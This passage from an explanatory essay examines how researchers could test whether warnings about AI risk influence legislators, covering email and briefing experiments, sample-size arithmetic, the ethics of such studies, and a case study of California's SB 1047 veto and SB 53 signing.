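How much a 34 percent rise matters depends on how many control offices engaged. The table shows the effect at three invented engagement rates for control offices, assuming each type of email went to a third of 7,300 offices. The last column gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Control offices that engaged | Offices sent a story that engaged | Extra offices per 1,000 | Plausible range for the 34 percent rise |
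|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7% | 7 | −8% to 76% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 17 | 8% to 60% |
| 20% | 26.8% | 68 | 22% to 46% |

A 34 percent rise would have been easy to distinguish from chance in this experiment if the control rate was 20 percent, but impossible if it was 2 percent. At the higher rate, the emails would also have reached ten times as many extra offices.

The difference between 28 and 34 percent is too small to justify preferring stories to facts. If 5 percent of control offices engaged, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7. Schiff and Schiff therefore describe the two as equally effective.

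Click rates can also be misleading. The control email linked to an organisation's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet, so some of the extra clicks may show only that people prefer a specific link to a general one. Security software can also generate clicks when it opens links to scan them. If 5 percent of control offices click and a story raises this to 6.7 percent, but software adds 5 points to both groups, the recorded rates are 10 and 11.7 percent, and a 34 percent rise appears to be 17 percent. Webinar attendance is a better measure because it takes an hour.

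### What random assignment rules out

Random assignment prevents bias from causes left out of the analysis, because on average it spreads them evenly across the groups. If an AI company lobbied hard in Ohio the week the emails went out, it would have lobbied offices that got the story and offices that got the control email about equally. The same goes for incidents and new model releases.

Random assignment also rules out reverse causation. A senator who is already drafting an AI bill may be more likely to click, but her bill can't have affected which email she received. The researchers don't need a record of private meetings, a list of incidents or an instrument that satisfies an exclusion restriction.

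This protection covers only what the researchers randomly assigned. Schiff and Schiff also found that offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI legislation. The researchers didn't randomly assign these traits, so the findings are correlations. Legislators in states without AI laws may have been more eager to learn about AI, or they may have differed in some other way.

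### What one email leaves open

Even the control group received an email from an AI organisation inviting them to learn about AI. The experiment therefore compares messages about AI, and can't show how getting one differs from getting none. Researchers who measure clicks can't avoid this, because an office that gets no email has nothing to click on. If they measured public acts such as sponsoring a bill, they could include a group that got no message.

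Every office had also already heard something about AI from the news, so the experiment measures the effect of one more message in late 2021, when people talked about AI far less than they do today. The same email might have less effect now because legislators have heard such stories many times, or more effect because an aide who has read about rogue AI agents is more likely to open it.

An email also bypasses most of the ways a national debate could affect policy. Voters don't see it, journalists don't report on it, party leaders don't have to answer it, and companies don't hire lobbyists to respond to it. Scaling up the effect of an email could therefore overstate what a national campaign would achieve, because a campaign may provoke counter-lobbying. It could also understate it, because a message may matter more when a legislator's voters have heard it too.

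Clicks don't show who read the message. In California an aide probably opens the email, but in a state where most legislators have no staff of their own, the legislator may open it. More engagement from well-staffed legislatures could just mean that more people there read email. An aide's interest can still matter, because aides draft bills and advise on votes, but an intern who clicks may not pass the message on.

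Offices also talk to each other, so spillover can hide part of the effect, as it can between states. If a fifth of the control offices hear the story from a colleague and react as if they had received it, the measured effect is a fifth too small. Forwarded emails cause a similar problem, because a click on a forwarded link may count as a click by the office that first received the email.

### From attention to support

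A legislator who engages with a message may still end up opposing what its sender wants. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes research at Penn State in which policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use when the sender mentioned their own experience of it. These results suggest that an AI experiment should measure support separately from engagement, since a story could increase engagement while reducing support.

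The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured an outcome closer to policy, whether legislators cosponsored a bill. He describes the experiment in a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. While working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, in a southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. He could then compare roughly 300 pairings of a legislator and a bill with a briefing to 900 without one. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills he briefed them on.

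Zelizer briefed each legislator on some bills and not others, so he could compare the same legislator's behaviour across the two groups. This meant a general enthusiasm for cosponsoring couldn't explain the result. He also found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed changed their positions, which is direct evidence of spillover.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), by contrast, reports four later experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and finds no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The difference may be due to the messenger, since Zelizer was working for legislators' colleagues, while a lobbyist works for a client. If so, the same warning about AI could have different effects coming from a caucus, a university or an AI company, and an experiment with one think tank would be weak evidence about other messengers.

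Some experiments have measured effects on what officials write. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration connects researchers with congressional offices that want evidence on children and families. A pilot with ten offices produced 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. In a later randomised trial in Congress, the collaboration increased the use of research evidence in bills on children and families, according to *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*. A similar trial on AI could test whether bills from offices that met AI researchers were more likely to mention safety tests or incident reports.

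A larger trial of this kind assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive emails and briefs from researchers and another 1,016 to a control group, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Scott (2023) reports that the method worked. But the trial measured how legislators used the language of COVID-19 research on social media, so it too measured what legislators said, not policy.

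### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

The clearest evidence that a message can change policy comes from local government in Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters, which tell people when their taxes are due and can mention fines or say that most people pay on time. Another 937 mayors got no invitation. Interviewers phoned officials 15 to 24 months later to ask whether their municipality sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

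Of the invited mayors, 37.9 percent attended. Comparing them directly with mayors who stayed away would be misleading, because younger and better-educated mayors were more likely to come. Hjort and colleagues instead used the invitation as an instrument for attendance. Mayors who went to the session became 10.3 percentage points more likely to use reminders, compared with 31.7 percent in the control group. Across everyone invited, that is about

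0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 points.

For someone deciding whether to send invitations, 3.9 is the relevant number.

The estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect on those who attended could be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Other results make a real effect more plausible. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to exaggerate, reported almost the same increase. Both groups' beliefs about how well the letters worked had also moved closer to the research. The session had no effect on electronic purchasing, which it didn't cover, or on financial incentives for taxpayers. If it had only made mayors think harder about tax, more of them might have adopted those incentives too.

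The Brazilian result doesn't transfer easily to AI laws. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they are cheap, simple and not obviously controversial, and because good studies show they work. A mayor can order them without a vote. A state senator persuaded by a warning about AI needs a majority in two chambers and usually the governor's signature, while companies lobby against her. No comparable set of trials shows which AI rules prevent harm, either. The Brazilian experiment is a better model for testing whether warnings lead agencies to adopt simple procedures, such as a checklist for buying AI software.

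### Asking staff directly

Surveys can reveal private opinions that never appear in public records. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who turn letters, lobbying and research into advice for a member of Congress. The survey got 101 responses, a rate of 9.6 percent, and included two experiments.

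Staff might not want to admit that a campaign donor had shaped their views, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked indirectly. They showed half the staffers a list of four groups and asked how many, though not which ones, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had given money to their member's campaign. The average answer was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which suggests that about 45 percent of staffers had gained a new perspective from a donor group. But the standard error is 27 percentage points, so the true share could be anything from zero to 98 percent. The question also doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conversation.

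In the other experiment, researchers asked staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters, how similar they were, the position they took and who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of staffers thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for members of a non-profit citizens' group.

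If staff treat real letters the same way, AI companies could reduce the influence of campaigners by asking their own employees to write. But each version went to only 17 to 36 staffers, the letters were hypothetical, and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The experiment also measured what staff thought about public opinion, not what the legislators they worked for did.

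The survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues followed directly from the email experiment. It went to the same mailing list and drew 129 replies from 44 states. In principle, researchers could compare the answers of respondents who had received a story, expert information or the control email to see whether the emails had changed opinions. But with about 43 responses per group, a difference would have to reach about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a single email is unlikely to have that much effect. The emails might also have influenced who replied, which would bias the comparison.

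Repeating the survey now would show how legislators' opinions have changed since ChatGPT appeared, but not whether warnings, incidents or their own use of chatbots changed them. To find that out, researchers would need to include a randomised message in the new survey and get many more responses.

### How many legislators would it take to detect an effect on bills?

Suppose researchers want to know whether an email leads legislators to sponsor AI bills. MultiState's count for 2025 works out at about 0.15 AI bills for each of the roughly 7,400 state legislators. Some legislators sponsor several, so assume that 10 percent would sponsor at least one during a session without the email. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

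7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

legislators, where p₀ is the share who sponsor a bill without the email and p₁ is the share who do so with it. The 7.84 combines the significance level and the desired power. If the email raises sponsorship from 10 to 12 percent, each group needs

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 = 3,834.

Two groups need 7,668 legislators, slightly more than the country has. The number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

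| Sponsorship without the email | Sponsorship with the email | Legislators needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 12% | 7,700 |
| 10% | 11% | 29,500 |
| 10% | 10.17% | 984,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic for a single email. If 5 percent of control offices engage, a 34 percent rise adds 1.7 offices per 100. If one in ten of those offices then sponsors a bill it would not otherwise have sponsored, sponsorship rises by 0.17 percentage points. An experiment with one email could not detect this effect, because it would need nearly a million legislators and no country has that many.

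Spillover makes the problem worse. To stop colleagues from passing the message to the control group, researchers could assign whole chambers instead of individual legislators. But members of the same chamber share a calendar, leaders and local news, so their decisions are partly alike. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of members per chamber and r is the correlation between members of the same chamber. With 75 members and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.48. The 7,400 state legislators then provide as much information as about 3,000 independent ones, enough to detect a rise from 10 to a little over 13 percent. Even this design would not stop messages from passing between states, as they do in Alex Bores's Signal group.

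Researchers can study fewer legislators if they control for past sponsorship. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with future sponsorship, the required sample falls by a quarter, from about 7,700 to 5,800. This would make the 2-point effect just detectable if the researchers randomized individual legislators and nobody shared the message.

Zelizer's design is more promising. In a legislature with 150 members and 16 AI bills, briefing each member on four random bills would give 600 member-bill pairs with a briefing and 1,800 without. If 10 percent of pairs would end in cosponsorship without a briefing, and there is no spillover between pairs, the experiment could detect a rise of about 4 percentage points. Running it in ten such legislatures would make a rise of 1.3 points detectable, but would take 6,000 briefings. At either size, it would test whether briefings increase support for existing AI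 bills, not whether warnings lead legislators to write new ones.

Most sponsored bills also don't become law. By MultiState's count, about one in eight AI bills did. Bills that legislators sponsor only because of an email may pass less often than that, if their sponsors care less about them. If committees have limited time, the extra bills could also displace others, so messages could lead to more bills without leading to more laws.

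### Is it right to experiment on officials?

Researchers usually ask people for consent before studying them, as Jacobson and colleagues did in their survey. They can't easily do this in an email experiment, because a legislator who knew they were counting her clicks might behave differently. The usual defence of skipping consent is that officials receive messages from interest groups all day and are free to ignore them. This defence is stronger when the sender is real, the facts are true and the webinar takes place. It doesn't cover invented constituents or false stories about AI harms, because officials who respond spend public time on people and problems that don't exist.

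Even honest emails take up public officials' time. If each email takes two minutes to read, an experiment that contacts 7,300 offices uses about 240 hours. Randomly varying the message adds no burden if a think tank would have emailed the offices anyway, but the mailing is an added burden if the researchers asked for it. An experiment too small to detect the effect it was designed to measure takes up that time and teaches little, so the sample-size calculation matters ethically as well as statistically. A study of whether one email changes bill sponsorship would be too small to justify the time it takes.

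A harder objection is that an experiment on policy is meant to change policy. If it works, residents may live under an AI law that exists partly because a computer randomly assigned their senator to receive a message. Those residents never agreed to take part, and a university ethics committee may count only the senator as a research subject. Schiff and Schiff ran little of this risk because they asked only for attention in their emails. The risk grows as experiments come closer to testing whether talk changes laws.

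One reply is that chance already affects which legislators hear which arguments, and an advocate without enough staff to brief everyone has to leave some out. Choosing whom to brief at random may be fairer than choosing those with the most useful committee seats. Legislators can still reject the advice, and a bill still has to pass in public. These are good reasons to study briefings that an organisation already plans to give, but much weaker reasons for a researcher to write a new warning and send it to a committee the night before a close vote. A cautious design would avoid close votes and let opponents of the bill reply.

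Withholding information could also do harm. If a briefing would help a legislator spot a serious flaw in an AI bill, putting her in the control group may hurt her constituents. Researchers can brief the control group after the session, but this ends the comparison and comes too late for that year's bills. If they already know the information is important and correct, they should probably give it to everyone and study something else.

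A partner such as an AI company or a campaign group could use a university's name to make its lobbying look neutral. US charities, including most private universities, may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and an email urging a legislator to sponsor a particular bill would normally count as lobbying. Researchers should say who paid for the messages and keep the right to publish results the partner dislikes. They should also keep individual clicks private, because a rival could use the fact that a legislator opened a story about police errors in an attack ad.

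Experiments can make officials less willing to talk to researchers or even to constituents. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that many congressional offices already had rules against taking part in surveys, although some staff made an exception because the study was academic and confidential. If several teams each email every state legislator about AI in the same year, more offices may adopt such rules, and even fewer would answer later surveys. Teams could instead share one large experiment, which would also bring them closer to the sample size they need.

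## How would these tests apply to one law, California's SB 53?

Researchers can check which explanations fit a law's history, although they can't observe what would have happened without the warnings that preceded it. California is an unusually good case because its legislature passed two bills on frontier models in 2024 and 2025, both by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, a narrower bill called SB 53, exactly a year later.

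### What happened when

The dates and votes for SB 1047 come from an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Most of those for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which reproduces the official history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 |
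| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it and commissions an expert report |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The experts publish a draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | The experts publish their final report |
| 8 July 2025 | Wiener expands SB 53 |
| 5 September 2025 | Legislators change the text for the last time |
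| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses the bill |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it 59–7 and the Senate 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it |

The Senate voted unanimously for SB 53 in May, when the bill protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster but did not yet require companies to publish safety plans. Wiener added that requirement in July, and eight senators voted against the final version. A study that used the May vote would wrongly find a consensus on safety rules.

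Newsom's experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured outside evaluation, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness about safety practices, but it didn't endorse any bill.

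### Writing the predictions down first

Almost any history can seem to support an explanation if the researcher chooses the evidence afterwards. She should therefore write down what each explanation predicts, and what would count against it, before reading the bill's file. Here is what she might write:

| Main cause | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside talk | Warnings grew after the veto, and campaigners' proposals reached the drafts before officials suggested them | Newsom already accepted the warnings when he vetoed SB 1047 |
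| Lobbying | The provisions companies disliked disappeared, and their opposition then softened | Newsom signed over strong company opposition |
| Incidents or new models | Officials changed the bill or their position after a particular event, and cited it | Legislators had passed a similar bill before the event |
| Talk produced by officials | New provisions followed the report that Newsom commissioned | The provisions were older than the report |

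These predictions are a weaker test than ones made in 2024 would have been, because anyone who followed SB 53 in the news already knows part of the answer. They still help, because each explanation has some evidence against it.

### What was different in 2025?

The text and the circumstances both changed between the veto and the signature, which leaves two of the four outcomes unknown:

| | Newsom's decision in 2024 | Newsom's decision in 2025 |
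|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047's text** | Veto | Unknown |
| **SB 53's text** | Unknown | Signature |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025. If he would have signed SB 53's text in 2024, the narrower text is enough to explain the different result, and new warnings and new models could have mattered only by changing what legislators wrote. If he would have signed SB 1047 in 2025, something other than the text changed his mind. We can't tell which is true from one veto and one signature, and a synthetic control for California would not show how he would have decided on each bill in the other year.

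Chance could also partly explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and later signed another. He vetoed 18 percent of the bills he received in 2024, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. If he had vetoed bills at random at that rate in both years, he would have vetoed and then signed about 15 percent (0.18 × 0.82) of the bills that reached him twice. He doesn't decide at random, but a veto followed by a signature is not rare enough to prove that anything important changed.

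The texts differed substantially. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the official summary for senators, describes both bills:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers must adopt them before training a model | Large developers must publish and follow them |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
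| Models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks | No release | No ban on release |
| New state board for frontier models | Yes | No |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

Some observers thought the bills had more in common than this suggests. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi argued that SB 1047 mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53 requires much the same of the largest companies. On this reading, Newsom accepted the core of the bill he had vetoed after Wiener dropped the more demanding parts.

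Newsom's explanation accounts for only some of the differences. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. He had also asked for rules that could adapt to new technology, and SB 53 partly meets that request by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year.

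### Did warnings persuade the governor?

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. If warnings after the veto had changed his mind, the message should have shown doubt about the danger. He may have overstated his agreement, since a governor who vetoes a bill from his own party has reasons to sound sympathetic. But if he meant it, later warnings didn't need to convince him that frontier models were dangerous.

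It is also unclear whether there was more talk about AI risk in 2025 than in 2024. The fight over SB 1047 was itself a large source of such talk, and Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the threats. A researcher who counted articles might well find more warnings before SB 1047 was vetoed than before SB 53 was signed. That would be evidence against a simple account in which more talk produces laws, though the talk in 2024 could have had a delayed effect.

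Campaigners have a stronger claim to have put the bills on the agenda. California lets outside organisations formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or helped to write it. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and responded to its veto with a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. So people who campaign about AI risk were directly involved in both bills. But Wiener might have written similar bills without them, and sponsors also lobby, so their involvement doesn't isolate the effect of public warnings.

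### Did companies get the bill they wanted?

Lobbying explains why SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 better than it explains why Newsom signed SB 53. SB 1047 was the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists in 2024, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. SB 53 left out several of SB 1047's most restrictive requirements.

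The removal of outside audits is the most useful clue. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that an earlier version of the bill required them, that legislators took them out in early September 2025, and that technology companies had fought such requirements. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation, so the experts' advice can't easily explain the removal. Pressure from companies can explain it, and so can concern about cost, because the Assembly's spending committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, a week before the text was final.

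Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three days after the last amendment. This timing fits the prediction that companies oppose a bill less after it becomes weaker. But Anthropic had also been more favourable to SB 1047 than its rivals were, and its co-founder Jack Clark told KQED that the company had worked with Wiener on the new bill. The endorsement came too late to change the text, but the company's earlier private work may have changed it.

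Newsom signed a bill that much of the industry still disliked, which counts against the lobbying explanation. Meta and OpenAI were among its loudest opponents, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs had written to Newsom seeking, as the subject line put it, "Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance" (Lehane, 2025). The company also warned publicly that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. In its letter on SB 1047 a year earlier, OpenAI had also supported federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024), so its general position changed little between the two bills.

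These positions are hard to code. The Senate's summary lists 48 supporters and eight opponents as of 9 September. All eight opponents are trade or business groups, and neither Meta nor OpenAI appears. The list of supporters omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before. The summary also quotes a letter against the bill from another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, but doesn't list it as an opponent. After the signing, Meta told KQED that the law was "a positive step". Companies have reason to speak well of a law they now have to obey, so researchers should date each statement and treat those made after the signing separately.

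### Did new models make the difference?

The legislature passed SB 1047 before the models of 2025 appeared, so those models weren't necessary for it to support rules for frontier AI. The models could still have influenced Newsom, who had asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

Bommasani and colleagues gave him some of that evidence. They reported that models had improved rapidly since the veto, partly because companies let them use more computing power while answering a question. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The group added several paragraphs of new evidence on risk between the March draft and the final report. Wiener expanded SB 53 three weeks after the final report, so the timing is consistent with the report having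 influenced the bill.

But much of this evidence consisted of companies' own warnings. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. The experts cited that statement and others like it, and Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the experts' summary in a press release, *What They Are Saying*. A researcher could code this chain as a change in capability, as executives' talk or as an official report, and each would be partly right.

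No sudden AI disaster led to SB 53 the way the Exxon Valdez spill led to new oil spill law. The Senate's summary justifies the bill mainly by future risks. Events in 2026 look more like a response to incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own security failures, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems.

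Even then, public explanations need checking against dates. At the signing of SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that "just this week" people had learned of real threats from AI agents (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The legislature had finished voting by the end of August, so that week's news can't explain its votes. McNerney also credited the experts' 2025 report.

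### Did Newsom commission his own reasons?

The explanation based on officials' own talk has some initial support. Newsom commissioned the report, and his office's announcement that he had signed SB 53 said the law built on the report's recommendations (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). As with the international report that Britain commissioned, a timeline that began with publication would miss the request for the report, which Newsom made nine months earlier.

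Encode AI (2025) said that the July amendments drew on the experts' recommendations. In a letter quoted in the Senate's summary, the Secure AI Project matched four parts of SB 53 to four passages in the experts' report. But one of those parts, whistleblower protection, was in the bill by the end of February, before the experts had published even a draft. The report may have strengthened the case for this protection, but a more likely source is SB 1047, which also included it.

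SB 1047 may have influenced the report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the draft report's principles closely followed the final version of the vetoed bill. The similarity is more surprising because Li, one of the report's three leaders, had lobbied against SB 1047, and Newsom doesn't seem to have chosen the group simply to approve Wiener's ideas. Campaigners' proposals could have passed through SB 1047 into the report and returned in SB 53 with more authority, in which case the report mediated the effect of outside talk. The experts and the campaigners could also have reached similar conclusions separately.

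New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, so a legislature could pass a frontier bill without a report like Newsom's. But this doesn't show whether Newsom would have signed such a bill without the report.

### Two negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. If researchers find an effect anyway, a confounder or a flaw in their method is probably responsible. They can use either an outcome that talk about AI risk should not change or talk that came too late to change the outcome.

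For the outcome, we can use California's AI laws on subjects unrelated to catastrophe, such as deepfakes. If Newsom had become readier to sign AI laws of every kind by 2025, he should have signed many more of these that year than in 2024. In his 2024 veto message he said he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, and the European Audiovisual Observatory puts his count at 17. In 2025 California enacted more than a dozen AI laws, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). These rough counts show no general surge, so whatever changed seems to have been specific to frontier bills.

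The test's main limit is that it can't separate the effect of talk from the effect of new models. Evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would affect a frontier bill but not a deepfake bill, and the same is true of warnings about such weapons. Warnings about catastrophe may also have influenced deepfake laws, which is the same problem as in comparing two kinds of AI bill within a state. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI law, and the share of AI bills that Newsom signed would be a better measure than the number.

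A researcher could measure the influence of talk about AI risk by comparing the law's wording with public statements. To test that measure, the researcher would apply it to statements made after 5 September 2025, when the text was final. Wiener's office issued a press release after the legislature had passed the bill, and it matches the law very closely. It describes published safety plans, whistleblower protections, the computing cluster and reports of serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Secure AI Project's letter matches the final law less well because it describes an earlier version, in which those reports went to the attorney general.

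By this measure, the press release influenced the law more than the letter did, which is impossible, so the method fails its negative control. It detects statements that describe the bill as well as statements that shaped it, and would have the same problem with statements from July or August. A researcher could improve the method by comparing each statement only with changes that legislators made afterwards.

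Talk after 5 September could still have affected the votes and the signature. A study of the signature would need to use talk after 29 September as its control, or talk after an earlier date if Newsom had decided before he signed. GovTech reported that he hinted at his support in a conversation with Bill Clinton the week before he signed. A coalition of technology and youth safety groups also wrote to him in September, possibly after he had decided.

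### What the case can and can't establish

Legislators were willing to regulate frontier models before the veto, the report and the models of 2025. SB 53 dropped several demanding parts of SB 1047, including its audit requirement. Pressure from companies or concern about cost would explain the loss of that requirement better than the experts' advice would. The report probably helped bring safety plans and incident reporting into SB 53, but it didn't introduce whistleblower protection. The attacks and security failures of 2026 came too late to affect the law's passage.

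This case can't show whether California would have had a frontier law without public warnings about AI. Campaigners worked on both bills, so imagining California without their warnings also means imagining it without their drafting and lobbying. The case also can't show how much of the change from veto to signature came from the weaker text, the report, new models or Newsom's political calculations. Assigning each a percentage would mean little if he needed both a weaker bill and expert support to sign. A result for one governor and one bill also might not hold elsewhere.

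Private records could settle several of these points:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Wiener's drafts and staff emails, January to July 2025 | Whether he had planned all along to restore the safety plans from SB 1047, and what he was waiting for |
| Marked-up copies of the bill, July to September 2025 | Who asked legislators to remove audits and add the revenue threshold |
| Newsom's staff memos on both bills | Which objections mattered in 2024, and whether new models or the report answered them |
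| Meeting logs for the governor's office | Which companies and campaigners reached him before he decided |
| The experts' correspondence and the comments on their draft | Whether Newsom's staff, companies or campaigners changed the recommendations |

The emails from around 1 July would be especially valuable. The US Senate rejected the proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules that day, and Wiener expanded SB 53 a week later. He may have been responding to the vote, to the experts' final report of 17 June, or to both. If his staff had the new text ready in May and held it until the vote, the report influenced the text less than its date suggests. The report had more influence if they started writing after it came out and copied its recommendations.

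Some of this evidence is already public. The published versions of SB 53 would show whether the audits were removed in the 2 September text, which followed the spending committee's vote, or in the 5 September text. The experts received more than 60 comments on their draft and summarised them without attributing them, though some commenters published their own. Private papers will be harder to get, because California's public records laws exempt much of the governor's correspondence and many legislative drafts. Companies and campaign groups can release their copies of what they sent without waiting for the state.
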